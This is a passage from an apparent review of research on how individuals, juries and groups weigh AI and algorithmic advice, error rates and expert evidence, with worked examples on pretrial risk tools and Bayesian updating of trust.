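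More recent work has looked at groups in which some members have less power than others. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate made a junior member feel less isolated in disagreeing, but its effect on decisions was subtle, and junior members questioned whether it was worth the mental effort. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), the devil's advocate argues for a rival to the group's favourite job applicant and is instructed not to invent facts about the applicants.

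Disagreement among AI systems seems to have much the same effect as disagreement among people. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), individuals who received advice from several AI systems at once followed it most when all the systems agreed. When the systems disagreed, people were less willing to follow the majority, but their decisions were not necessarily more accurate.

### Pairs who decide before they see the advice

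In *When in Doubt! Understanding the Role of Task Characteristics on Peer Decision-Making*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) had 128 pairs of online volunteers plan three trips by choosing the best of ten routes. Each person chose alone, then discussed the choice with a partner. The pair then saw a recommendation from an AI system, which was right on two of the three trips, and discussed the choice again before giving a joint answer.

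Some pairs had to consider four factors, such as fares and travel time, while others had to consider eight. Separately, some pairs received exact information, while others received ranges and probabilities. Every pair therefore appears in two rows of this table:

| Version of the task | Individuals' first choices correct | Pairs' final choices correct | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four factors | 76% | 79% | 56% |
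| Eight factors | 55% | 62% | 51% |
| Exact information | 87% | 91% | 65% |
| Ranges and probabilities | 45% | 51% | 43% |

In every version of the experiment, final choices were more accurate than first choices. The experiment cannot show that discussion was the reason, because nobody worked alone with the AI and the pairs gave their joint answers only after both the discussion and the AI's advice.

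Pairs given exact information were right 91% of the time with an AI that was right 67% of the time, so they must have rejected most of its bad advice. Pairs given vaguer information agreed with the AI less often and were right only 51% of the time, which is worse than if they had accepted all its recommendations.

The crowdworkers who used COMPAS tended to rely on the tool when they were unsure, but these pairs did the opposite. This may be because the pairs had already committed to a route and defended it to a partner before they received the advice, while the COMPAS groups saw the prediction first. But route planning is also more familiar than predicting crime, so people may have been more willing to trust their own judgement.

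### Six jurors and two experts

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, studied whether discussion helps jurors recognise the better of two scientific experts. Thirty-two mock juries of six students each listened to a recorded trial in which a man blamed his colon cancer on exposure at work to industrial chemicals called PCBs. One expert described a study linking PCBs to cancer in rats, and the other described a study that found no link.

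One of the two studies was always much better. It had a control group, gave the rats realistic doses and had passed peer review, while the other had none of these. The researchers varied which side had the better study and gave the experts similar credentials and pay, so they could count a verdict as accurate if it favored the side with the better study.

In every version, lawyers attacked both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for one side. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors gave a verdict individually, discussed the case for up to half an hour in search of a unanimous verdict, then gave their individual verdicts again. They also rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6:

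| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyers attacked credentials only** | | |
| Expert with the stronger study | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Expert with the weaker study | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| **A lawyer also attacked the weaker study** | | |
| Expert with the stronger study | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Expert with the weaker study | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Even jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts about equally at first. A large gap between the ratings appeared only after the discussion, and jurors did not come to distrust both experts.

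The effect on individual verdicts is less clear. Each jury had three members who enjoyed demanding thinking and three who did not. Salerno and colleagues report that discussion made both types more accurate when a lawyer had attacked the weaker study. When the lawyers had attacked only credentials, jurors who disliked demanding thinking became slightly less accurate, though the decline fell just short of statistical significance. Yet the average score combining accuracy and confidence rose by about 1.2 points on a 22-point scale in both conditions.

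Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the stronger science supported. The rest chose the other verdict or ran out of time. This is surprising because the average juror had leaned towards the stronger science before the discussion.

### Why talk about credentials helped

Jurors rightly focused on the content of the experts' testimony, which was the subject of about 80% of their comments on the experts. Another 14% concerned credentials, fees, manner of speaking and similar matters. However, juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to these matters were more likely to reach the accurate verdict. This is odd, because the experts' credentials were too similar to show whose study was better.

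This seems to be because these comments helped some jurors persuade others. In juries that had heard the attack on the weaker study, jurors who had favoured the stronger science from the start seemed more persuasive to their fellow jurors the more of their comments concerned credentials and the like. Jurors who favoured the weaker science became less persuasive when they talked this way.

When a verdict must be unanimous, jurors have to persuade everyone, including people who can't follow an argument about control groups or don't find it interesting. Those people may more easily understand that an expert often testifies for companies. A juror who has already judged the science correctly can use both arguments and persuade more of the group.

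The tactic could backfire in a real trial, where the expert with the weaker study may have the more impressive credentials. The evidence for it is also fragile. At the level of whole juries, the relationship was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and its 95% confidence interval included zero. Jurors chose whether to talk about credentials, so those who did may have been more persuasive for other reasons.

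A juror who understands a likelihood ratio would likewise have to find a way to persuade people who have misread it.

### When discussion spreads mistakes

Jurors can also pick up errors from one another. Cullen and colleagues describe an experiment by Thorley and colleagues in which people watched a trial and then read a transcript of jurors discussing it. Some transcripts contained six false statements that favoured the prosecution. People who read these were more likely to remember the false statements as trial evidence, and those who did so were more likely to convict.

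In their first experiment, Cullen and colleagues had 275 Australians read about an alleged sexual assault and discuss it online with two fake jurors, whose messages the researchers had written in advance. The fake jurors gave wrong answers to four questions about the case, such as how long the two people had known each other. Participants later attributed 19% of the false details to the trial. The type of error had no detectable effect on verdicts, perhaps because 88% of participants already favoured conviction. Many had also guessed that something was wrong with the discussion.

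In a second experiment, 339 people read a written discussion of a more evenly balanced case. The false statements favoured either the prosecution or the defence. For example, the complainant had gone to the police after one month, but a juror in the transcript said either one day or two months.

| False statements favoured | Guilty verdicts before reading the discussion | Guilty verdicts afterwards |
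|---|---|---|
| The prosecution | 66% | 75% |
| The defence | 67% | 49% |

False memories did not explain this shift. People may have found the statements persuasive when they read them, even if they later remembered that the statements came from a juror.

Half of the participants read a warning from the judge that other jurors might misremember the facts, with an instruction to try to correct such errors. The warning had no significant effect on memory or verdicts. Only 6.5% of the people who received it mentioned it when they summarised the judge's instructions, so many may have paid it little attention.

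These experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because participants could not challenge the false statements. In a live jury, someone who remembered the correct date could say so. But a misread statistic may be harder to correct than a date, because if one juror mistakes a likelihood ratio for the odds of guilt, the others may well have done the same.

### How much these groups resemble real ones

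The experiments differ in ways that could affect how much a group relies on a tool:

| Experiment | Group | How it decided | Reward | Information about performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues (2023) | Two or three crowdworkers, by chat | Everyone had to agree | 40 cents per correct answer | Results on eight practice cases |
| Chiang and colleagues (2024) | Two or three online volunteers, by chat | Majority vote | 40 cents per correct answer | Results on eight practice cases |
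| Salimzadeh and Gadiraju | Two online volunteers, by chat | Both had to agree | Fixed hourly pay | No accuracy figure |
| Salerno and colleagues | Six students, in person | Unanimous verdict within half an hour | Course credit | Quality of the experts' studies |

The stakes were low in all of these studies. A group that stands to lose 40 cents has little reason to keep arguing when it could let the tool decide. Jurors who might send someone to prison would probably argue for longer, but longer discussions are not necessarily better. In an unplanned analysis, Salerno and colleagues found that juries that made more comments were less likely to reach the accurate verdict, perhaps because divided juries had more to argue about.

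A larger group is more likely to include someone who can spot a mistake. If the group must agree, that person has time to persuade the others, but a deadlocked group also has a reason to use the tool as a tiebreaker. These experiments can't separate the two effects, because none of them compared different decision rules on the same task.

The groups also had little performance information to discuss. Those that judged defendants had seen a tool's results on only eight practice cases. The mock juries' task was closest to correcting a misread error rate, because jurors had to work out why one study deserved less weight. Discussion helped them most after a lawyer had told them what to look for. A lawyer who explains what an error rate leaves out might help a jury's discussion in the same way.

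## How do people decide what accuracy is good enough?

Whether a court or agency should use a tool depends on its accuracy, how bad each kind of error is, and what the tool would replace. People who agree on every figure can therefore still disagree about adopting it. Most of the evidence on how people make this choice comes from members of the public, although a few studies included professionals.

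### Same figures, different decisions

Suppose that a court would detain everyone whom the tool from the 1,000-defendant example flags. It would detain 240 people who would not have reoffended and release 60 who would. Two county officials accept these numbers. One thinks that releasing someone who reoffends is as bad as detaining someone needlessly, and the other thinks it is twice as bad. To compare policies, each official multiplies the number of missed reoffenders by one or two and adds the needless detentions (the judges' results are invented):

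| Policy | Missed reoffenders | Needless detentions | Total, if equally bad | Total, if a missed reoffender is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 200 | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Follow the tool | 60 | 240 | 300 | 360 |
| Leave it to the judges | 110 | 210 | 320 | 430 |
| Detain everyone | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

The first official would release everyone and the second would follow the tool. Compared with releasing everyone, following the tool catches 140 reoffenders but needlessly detains 240 people. That is worthwhile only for someone who thinks a missed reoffender is more than 1.7 times as bad as a needless detention (240 / 140). Someone who puts the figure above 9.3 (560 / 60) would do better to detain everyone.

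If releasing everyone is not an option, both officials prefer the tool to these judges, so they no longer disagree. They would need the judges' error rates to know that, and courts rarely have them.

The same weights determine how high a risk justifies detention. If a missed reoffender is *c* times as bad as a needless detention, detention is justified when the chance of reoffending is above 1 / (1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for the first official and 33% for the second. A flagged defendant has a 37% chance of reoffending, so only the second official would favor detention. Different views of how bad each error is might also explain why data scientists and domain experts in the RiskEval focus groups disagreed about which risks count as high.

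### An alarm that texts and an alarm that calls the police

How serious an error is depends partly on what happens after the tool produces an output. Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, asked 50 volunteers about imaginary systems, including a home alarm that reacts when a stranger enters alone. One version texts the owner, and the other calls the police. Participants read how often each system had been right and wrong, then rated how acceptable they would find its accuracy.

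The researchers varied precision, which is another name for positive predictive value, and recall, which is the share of true cases that the system catches. They estimated how much people cared about each with a weight α:

score = precision^α × recall^(1 − α)

An α of 0.5 means that people care about both equally, and a higher α means that they care more about avoiding false alarms. Among the 24 people assigned to judge both alarms, α was 0.42 for the text message and 0.53 for the police call.

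Suppose one alarm catches every stranger but half its alerts are false, while another never gives a false alert but misses half the strangers. If the alarms send text messages, the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.67. If they call the police instead, the second scores higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.69. The F1 score, a common summary of precision and recall, is the same for both alarms, so it would not show this difference.

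The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the difference in α ran from 0.01 to 0.22. Homeowners also deal with their own false alarms, whereas an official who approves a risk tool is not the person jailed because of its errors. Still, a facial recognition system could similarly be accurate enough to suggest whose records to check but not to justify an arrest.

Kay and colleagues also asked 22 people to rate weather forecasts they already used, then imaginary forecasts with stated accuracies. At the same level of accuracy, people were more lenient towards the forecasts they used. They may have grown used to the errors, or already stopped using the apps they disliked. If the first explanation is right, an agency that consults people before it introduces a tool may hear more objections than it would a year later.

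### Crime, wrongful detention and fairness

*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) studied these trade-offs in a survey of about 9,000 US adults. Each respondent saw ten pairs of imaginary decision-makers, who decided on either pretrial release or bank loans, and chose the better one in each pair. The profiles gave a crime or loan default rate and separate false positive rates for white people and minorities. The gap between the two false positive rates served as a fourth measure, unfairness.

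The table shows how far a rise of one percentage point in each measure lowered the chance that respondents chose a decision-maker, also in percentage points:

| Measure | Pretrial release | Bank loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| False positive rate, minorities | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| False positive rate, white people | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Gap between the false positive rates | 0.2 | 0.8 |

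Bansak and Paulson conclude that the public cares most about efficiency, particularly low crime and default rates, and least about fairness. This order was the same for pretrial release and lending decisions, and broadly stable across political parties and racial groups. But the survey split false positives into two rates. In pretrial release, a one-point rise in both rates lowers support for a decision-maker by 1.4 points, while a one-point rise in the crime rate lowers it by 1.1.

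It is also unclear how many crimes respondents had in mind. The survey described the crime rate as the percentage of defendants who commit a crime after a mistaken release, while the paper treats it as a false negative rate. In the 1,000-defendant example, one point on the false negative rate is two people, but 1% of all defendants is ten people. One point on both false positive rates is eight people. If respondents were thinking of the false negative rate, they treated a missed reoffender as about three times as bad as a needless detention (1.1 / 2 compared with 1.4 / 8), which would justify using the tool instead of releasing everyone. If they were thinking of a percentage of all defendants, they treated a missed reoffender as only about 0.6 times as bad, which would not justify it. A county therefore could not use these answers to decide whether to adopt the tool.

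When the researchers asked directly about priorities for pretrial release, 54% of respondents put a low crime rate first, 26% equal false positive rates and 20% low false positive rates. Fairness thus ranked higher in respondents' stated priorities than in their choices. The profiles did not show the gap in false positive rates, so respondents had to calculate it, and some may not have done so. However, respondents who spent longer on the survey or had a degree gave the gap no more weight than others did. Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may have felt that they ought to endorse it.

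Respondents gave the four measures similar relative weights whether they were evaluating humans or algorithms. They disagreed about whether humans or algorithms perform better in reality. In the pretrial scenario, about 40% thought that judges were both fairer and better at keeping crime low, and about a third thought that algorithms were. When a judge competed with an algorithm, respondents chose the judge 7.6 percentage points more often, although the performance figures were equally good on average. An algorithm needed a crime rate eight points lower to be chosen as often as a judge. The survey offered only decisions made entirely by a human or entirely by an algorithm, so it doesn't show what people would accept from a tool that advises a judge.

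### Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

A more accurate tool may be harder to explain. To find out how the public would choose, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries, panels that hear evidence on a policy question. Each had 18 members, who spent five days listening to expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. They then voted individually for one of three imaginary systems:

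| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as a human expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than a human expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, the panels thought mainly about lives saved and organs wasted. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, saying "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In criminal justice, members wanted an explanation that could help an offender change and let people challenge a biased decision. Some also distrusted the accuracy figure. One thought accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective, and another doubted that AI could judge anyone's potential to reoffend.

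The witnesses may have contributed to this contrast. In the medical cases, the panels heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke patients. In the other cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from people the systems would assess.

Surveys find a similar preference for accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2022 survey in which people set a slider between interpretability and accuracy for five applications. They valued interpretability but gave priority to accuracy. Professionals may feel differently. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though they did not have to give up any accuracy for it. The trade-off is not inevitable, because a simple model sometimes predicts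 as well as a complex one.

Members of the citizens' juries did not vote on the systems before their discussions, so the results can't show whether discussion changed anyone's verdict. The two juries heard the same evidence but voted differently on recruitment. Manchester's members split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 members chose the middle one. Their discussions may have gone differently, or the two groups may have held different views from the start.

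### Votes before and after discussion

*Better Together?*, by Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, did record votes before and after. (This is not the child-welfare trial mentioned earlier, which has the same title.) The researchers asked 43 people in Austria without AI expertise whether the public employment agency should introduce a system that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. A private company had developed such a system for the agency, which never put it into use. Participants read a short newspaper article and voted, then studied cards that explained the system and voted again. Twelve did this alone. The other 31 worked in eight groups, which also had to reach a joint decision before the second private vote.

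| Participants | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of domain experts, such as job counsellors (16 people) | 5 | 2 |
| Groups of job-seekers (8 people) | 4 | 4 |
| Groups from the general public (7 people) | 1 | 5 |
| People working alone (12 people) | 4 | 2 |

Eleven of the 31 group members changed their votes, compared with two of the 12 people who worked alone. But the changes in groups went both ways, so the number of supporters in groups rose only from 10 to 11. The samples are too small to show that discussion caused the extra changes.

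In one group, three of the four members turned against the system after one of them read out how it scored people. It rated men above women and counted caring duties only against women. The group's new reason for its verdict was unrelated to how often the system was right.

Another group agreed too early. Three of its four members had opposed the system, but all four came to support it after little discussion of how it worked. One argued that even a flawed system was better than a counsellor who dislikes you, which at least compares the system with what it would replace. Another said that AI was coming anyway. A third agreed for the sake of "an overall solution", and the fourth said yes while leaning towards no. All were retired, and some remarked that the system would not affect them. Schmude and colleagues hesitate to call this groupthink, because members voiced their doubts openly. All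 four also voted yes in private afterwards, so they were not just going along in public.

A group's decision can also differ from what most of its members privately think. One group of five job-seekers decided against the system, although three of them voted for it privately before and after the discussion.

People who worked alone did better on factual questions about the system than people in groups, though they were also more likely to have been to university. They often calculated a fictional job-seeker's exact score, which no group did. Several said they missed hearing other views. Groups may therefore be useful for discussing whether a system is acceptable, but their members might do well to work through the figures alone first, as some groups did before judging individual cases.

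### When accuracy means agreement with the past

In *Deliberating with AI* (Zhang, Walker and colleagues, 2023), nine students and seven academics at a US university built simple models of master's admissions from 2,207 past applications. The models were about 75% to 80% accurate when they used all the available information, with accuracy measured as agreement with past admissions committees. A false positive was an applicant whom a model accepted but a committee had rejected, and nobody knew how the rejected applicants would have done in the program.

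Nearly all the students preferred a model with more false positives, which one student described as "erring on the side of giving people a chance". The academics preferred fewer false positives. One academic worried that it would be worse to admit a student who could not succeed, and that the university would be responsible. Much like the two county officials, the students and academics disagreed about which kind of error was worse.

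Some participants in the exercise also questioned whether the model should match past decisions, since a model that was 100% accurate would have repeated all of them, including the unfair ones. One student suggested looking at the applicants on whom the model and the committees disagreed, to see whether the committees had unfairly rejected particular groups. An academic wanted a more accurate model but also saw the remaining errors as a chance to improve admissions. Another objected to reinforcing past committees' decisions and preferred to look for ways to help future committees.

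All 16 participants opposed fully automated admissions, so a higher accuracy rate might not have changed their verdict. The students and academics met separately so that the academics' authority wouldn't inhibit the students. The study therefore can't show whether either group could have persuaded the other about which error was worse.

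## How do prior beliefs about technology change the weight given to evidence?

Someone with long experience of a tool should change their mind less after a few errors than someone who is new to it, so a strong prior belief can be reasonable. It is a mistake when people hold it more firmly than their experience justifies, or judge new evidence by whether they like the result. In experiments, lay people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's until they see the algorithm make mistakes. They also carry expectations from one task to the next. Most participants were students or online volunteers.

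### How far should 20 results move someone?

Suppose that two caseworkers both believe a tool is 95% accurate. One holds this belief as firmly as if they had checked 100 outputs and found 95 correct. The other's belief is worth only ten outputs. Both then see the tool get 14 out of 20 cases right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, again amounts to adding the real results to the imagined ones:

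- Firm belief: (95 + 14) / (100 + 20) = 91%
- Loose belief: (9.5 + 14) / (10 + 20) = 78%

Two people can start with the same estimate of a tool's accuracy, see the same results, and correctly reach different conclusions if one held the original estimate more firmly. A sceptic who was just as firm in thinking the tool 50% accurate would move up to 53% after seeing those results, so the sceptic and the firm believer would end up slightly closer together.

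Researchers can measure how firm a belief is by asking what the person would think after one more correct answer and after one more wrong one. Suppose two caseworkers both estimate that a tool is right 95% of the time, but one holds that belief more firmly. A single wrong answer should lower that caseworker's estimate to 94% and the other's to 86%. The formula gives the same result whether the firmness comes from checking 100 outputs, which justifies it, or from watching television, which does not.

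### Judging a study by its conclusion

Biased assimilation means judging the quality of evidence by whether it agrees with what one already believes. The classic experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They gave 48 Stanford students two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. Half of the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods between students, so a better method could not explain the overall pattern. Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, give the students' average ratings of how well each study was done, on a scale from −8 to 8:

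| | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents of the death penalty | −2.1 | −0.3 |

After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed, a pattern known as attitude polarization. The ratings may arise partly because people work harder to evaluate evidence they dislike. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs and tried harder to refute them. A police chief who believes in facial recognition might likewise search a critical test for flaws and skim a favourable one.

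Later work supports the finding on ratings much better than the finding on polarization. Guess and Coppock got very similar ratings from 118 people in 2014. But the original evidence for polarization came from students' own reports of how their views had changed, and every student saw both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw on each side, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they received. They add that no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), however, call polarization real but infrequent in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*.

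Even the lopsided ratings could come from sound reasoning. Suppose half of all validation studies are good and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. A study concludes that a tool is unreliable. Someone who was 90% sure the tool was reliable would expect a good study to reach that conclusion only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), compared with 50% for a bad study. The chance that the study is good is therefore 18 / (18 + 50), or 26%, for this person, and 62% for someone who was only 10% sure the tool was reliable.

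These two people have good reason to disagree about the study's quality, but both should trust the tool less than before. The first person's confidence should fall from 90% to 79%, and the second's from 10% to 5%. Guess and Coppock also found that people who rated evidence in opposite ways changed their views in the same direction.

Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that polarization can also be rational. They discuss a 1991 experiment by Plous in which people read about a false alarm that briefly put US nuclear forces on heightened alert before officials caught the error. Supporters of nuclear deterrence thought it was safer afterward, while opponents thought it was less safe. Benoît and Dubra argue that many supporters probably held their view because they thought safeguards mattered most, so one more error caught in time would reassure them.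 A false face match that an examiner catches could similarly divide people, depending on whether they care more about the software or the human check.

This theory predicts that people will not polarize over unfamiliar kinds of evidence, because their existing views do not depend on how they interpret such evidence. Consistent with this, Benoît and Dubra cite a finding by Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) that people did not polarize over affirmative action when the arguments seemed new to them.

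An experiment could distinguish bias from sound reasoning by removing the legitimate reasons to discount the evidence. Researchers would ask participants how accurate they think an unfamiliar tool is and how sure they are, then randomly assign them to watch it do well or badly on cases with known answers, so that they could not dismiss the results as the product of a flawed study. Researchers would use the initial answers to calculate how much each participant should revise their estimate. Biased participants would revise their estimates too little mainly when the results were unwelcome, whereas cautious participants would do so whether the results were welcome or not.

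### Do people prefer algorithms or other people?

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 in the first group and 149 in the second.

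The preference for algorithmic advice also appeared when people predicted the popularity of songs and who would find whom attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected the opposite.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed in *Algorithm Aversion* how easily people give up on an algorithm. In their first study, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done relative to their classmates. Some saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next predictions or their own.

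In all four studies, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Most of those who saw both the model's and the human's predictions had watched the model do better. Seeing the model's errors consistently reduced confidence in the model, but seeing the human's larger errors reduced confidence in the human in only one study.

Participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model, because they had read that it was sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", then saw it miss by an average of 23 percentile points. But they were wrong to prefer a human forecaster who missed by an average of 27. People who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human.

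The two sets of results are compatible. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in human forecasts. Logg and colleagues gave people no feedback on accuracy, so they measured trust when it is usually highest. Trust also depends on whom the algorithm is compared with. When Logg and colleagues reused one of the earlier forecasting tasks without feedback, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore overconfidence. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people accept imperfect algorithms more readily if they can adjust the forecasts even slightly, as judges can when they are allowed to depart from a risk score.

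Larger reviews suggest that the type of task matters as well. In a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, summarised by MIT Sloan, people tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they tended to prefer humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) conducted a meta-analysis of consumer research and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations) that varied with the setting and with what researchers called the system.

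These findings might help explain why judges seem more willing to accept DNA software than risk scores. Comparing DNA profiles looks like a technical task, whereas a judge passing sentence is supposed to consider the individual. But this explanation is extrapolated from studies that are mostly about shopping, forecasting and other everyday uses.

### Objective machines and the "CSI effect"

Defence lawyers described to Jin and Salehi a belief that machines are objective. This belief is partly right, since software has no grudge against a defendant, but software can still make the same mistake every time. Knowing that a tool has no motive to lie should therefore carry very little weight compared with test results.

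Several of these lawyers also blamed the "CSI effect", named after a television drama in which investigators use forensic science to solve crimes. Prosecutors worry that jurors who watch such programmes acquit guilty people when there is no scientific evidence, while defence lawyers worry that these jurors accept DNA evidence without question.

The National Institute of Justice's *The 'CSI Effect'* (2008) reports a 2006 survey of 1,027 people summoned for jury duty in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The survey tested prosecutors' complaint that *CSI* makes jurors less willing to convict without scientific evidence. Nearly half (46%) of respondents expected scientific evidence in every criminal case, and 73% expected DNA evidence in rape cases. *CSI* viewers expected more scientific evidence than non-viewers, but in nine of 13 scenarios they were just as likely to convict without it. The differences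 in the other four were inconsistent. For example, viewers were less likely to convict in a rape case without DNA evidence, but more likely to convict in a burglary case with a witness and no fingerprints.

The researchers suggested a broader "tech effect" instead, in which everyone's expectations rise as technology spreads. This is plausible, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that expectations rose. Respondents also answered questions about hypothetical cases, and real jurors might behave differently.

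The survey asked about missing evidence, so it is little help in judging whether jurors believe DNA evidence too readily. Thompson and Newman's experiment is more relevant. People in it undervalued a shoeprint but not DNA evidence. Their prior beliefs about the two methods seem to have made a difference, but their error was trusting the shoeprint too little.

Prior beliefs about technology may influence lawyers too. Some of Jin and Salehi's participants said that defence attorneys who see DNA evidence sometimes assume the case is lost and accept a plea deal without examining the software. If so, a case can end because of that assumption before any judge or juror hears an error rate.

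### Carrying trust from one tool to another

People naturally base their first expectations of a new tool on similar tools they know. The risk is that they may treat experience with one tool as if it were experience with the other. Jin and Salehi's participants described judges doing this by extending their trust in ordinary DNA tests to DNA-mixture software.

Suppose a judge believes that ordinary DNA tests are right 99% of the time, then learns that a mixture program was right on 80 of 100 difficult samples. If the judge counts the earlier belief as worth 1,000 tests of the new program, the estimate for the program hardly moves:

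(990 + 80) / (1,000 + 100) = 97%

If the judge counts the original belief about ordinary tests as worth only ten tests, the estimate drops to 82%. That belief could be accurate in both cases, and the judge's mistake would be to overestimate how well it applies to mixtures.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured this kind of transfer with 240 US adults. Participants used what appeared to be one AI assistant for three tasks in random order. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

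People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this could reflect temperament, since an optimist will give high estimates throughout. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left people's estimates out of the analysis. Because the order of tasks was random, this suggests that experience carried over from one task to the next.

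Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict. Participants knew they were using the same assistant and did not know how its abilities varied, so one task gave them some reason to adjust their expectations for the next. A police force that buys face search and number plate software from the same company could learn a little about one from the other. Whether a carry-over of 3 or 4 points in 10 is too much depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated, which the participants could not have known.

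Distrust can also spread from one algorithm to others. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

Within each task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. In the earlier example, the caseworker with the loose belief should drop from 95% to 86% after one wrong answer, but would stop at about 91%. The researchers had worked out how firm each person's belief was by asking in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate, so firm beliefs do not explain the small adjustments. People may instead have misjudged in advance how much a single answer would sway them.

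### Does expertise help?

There is only weak evidence that professionals weigh a tool's advice better than lay people do. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 online volunteers and 70 people who worked in US national security. One question was whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The volunteers gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their accuracy suffered. But the accuracy result rests on only a few questions, and on one of them, the advice was a 12% chance of an event that did happen.

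Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay participants. Everyone took a short lesson on how to praise students well, then judged whether examples of praise met the standard. An AI system that was right 80% of the time advised them on most of the tasks. The table separates the answers people gave with and without its advice, which the paper's overall averages combine:

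| | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI | Lay people alone | Lay people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Errors on tasks the AI got right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| Errors on tasks the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |

The AI's advice influenced both the tutors and the lay participants, but the lay participants more. The tutors resisted more of both the bad and the good advice, which lowered their overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. Without AI, the tutors were no better than the lay participants, so they had little reason to trust themselves more. Either group would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers.

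However, the two groups' gains in accuracy did not differ significantly, so the tutors' smaller gain could be due to chance. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39, which may have affected how they used the advice.

The RiskEval study found the reverse, with domain experts revising their estimates more often than crowdworkers. Experts who mistook the tool for the one they used at work may have trusted it more from the start. Being a professional does not seem to make people consistently more or less likely to rely on an algorithm.

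Familiarity with the technology has no consistent effect. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who knew more about AI expected it to be more accurate. But Logg and colleagues found that people who said they knew what an algorithm was took less advice from both algorithms and humans. A general tendency to trust automation had a clearer effect in the Biswas experiment, where each extra point on a five-point trust scale added about 8 points to the accuracy people expected.

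Experience with a tool should strengthen a belief about it only if the user finds out whether the tool was right. An officer who has run 500 face searches but found out whether the result was correct in only 20 has 20 results to learn from, and those 20 are weaker evidence if most came from cases that ended in a conviction.

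## What helps people tell a tool's right answers from its wrong ones?

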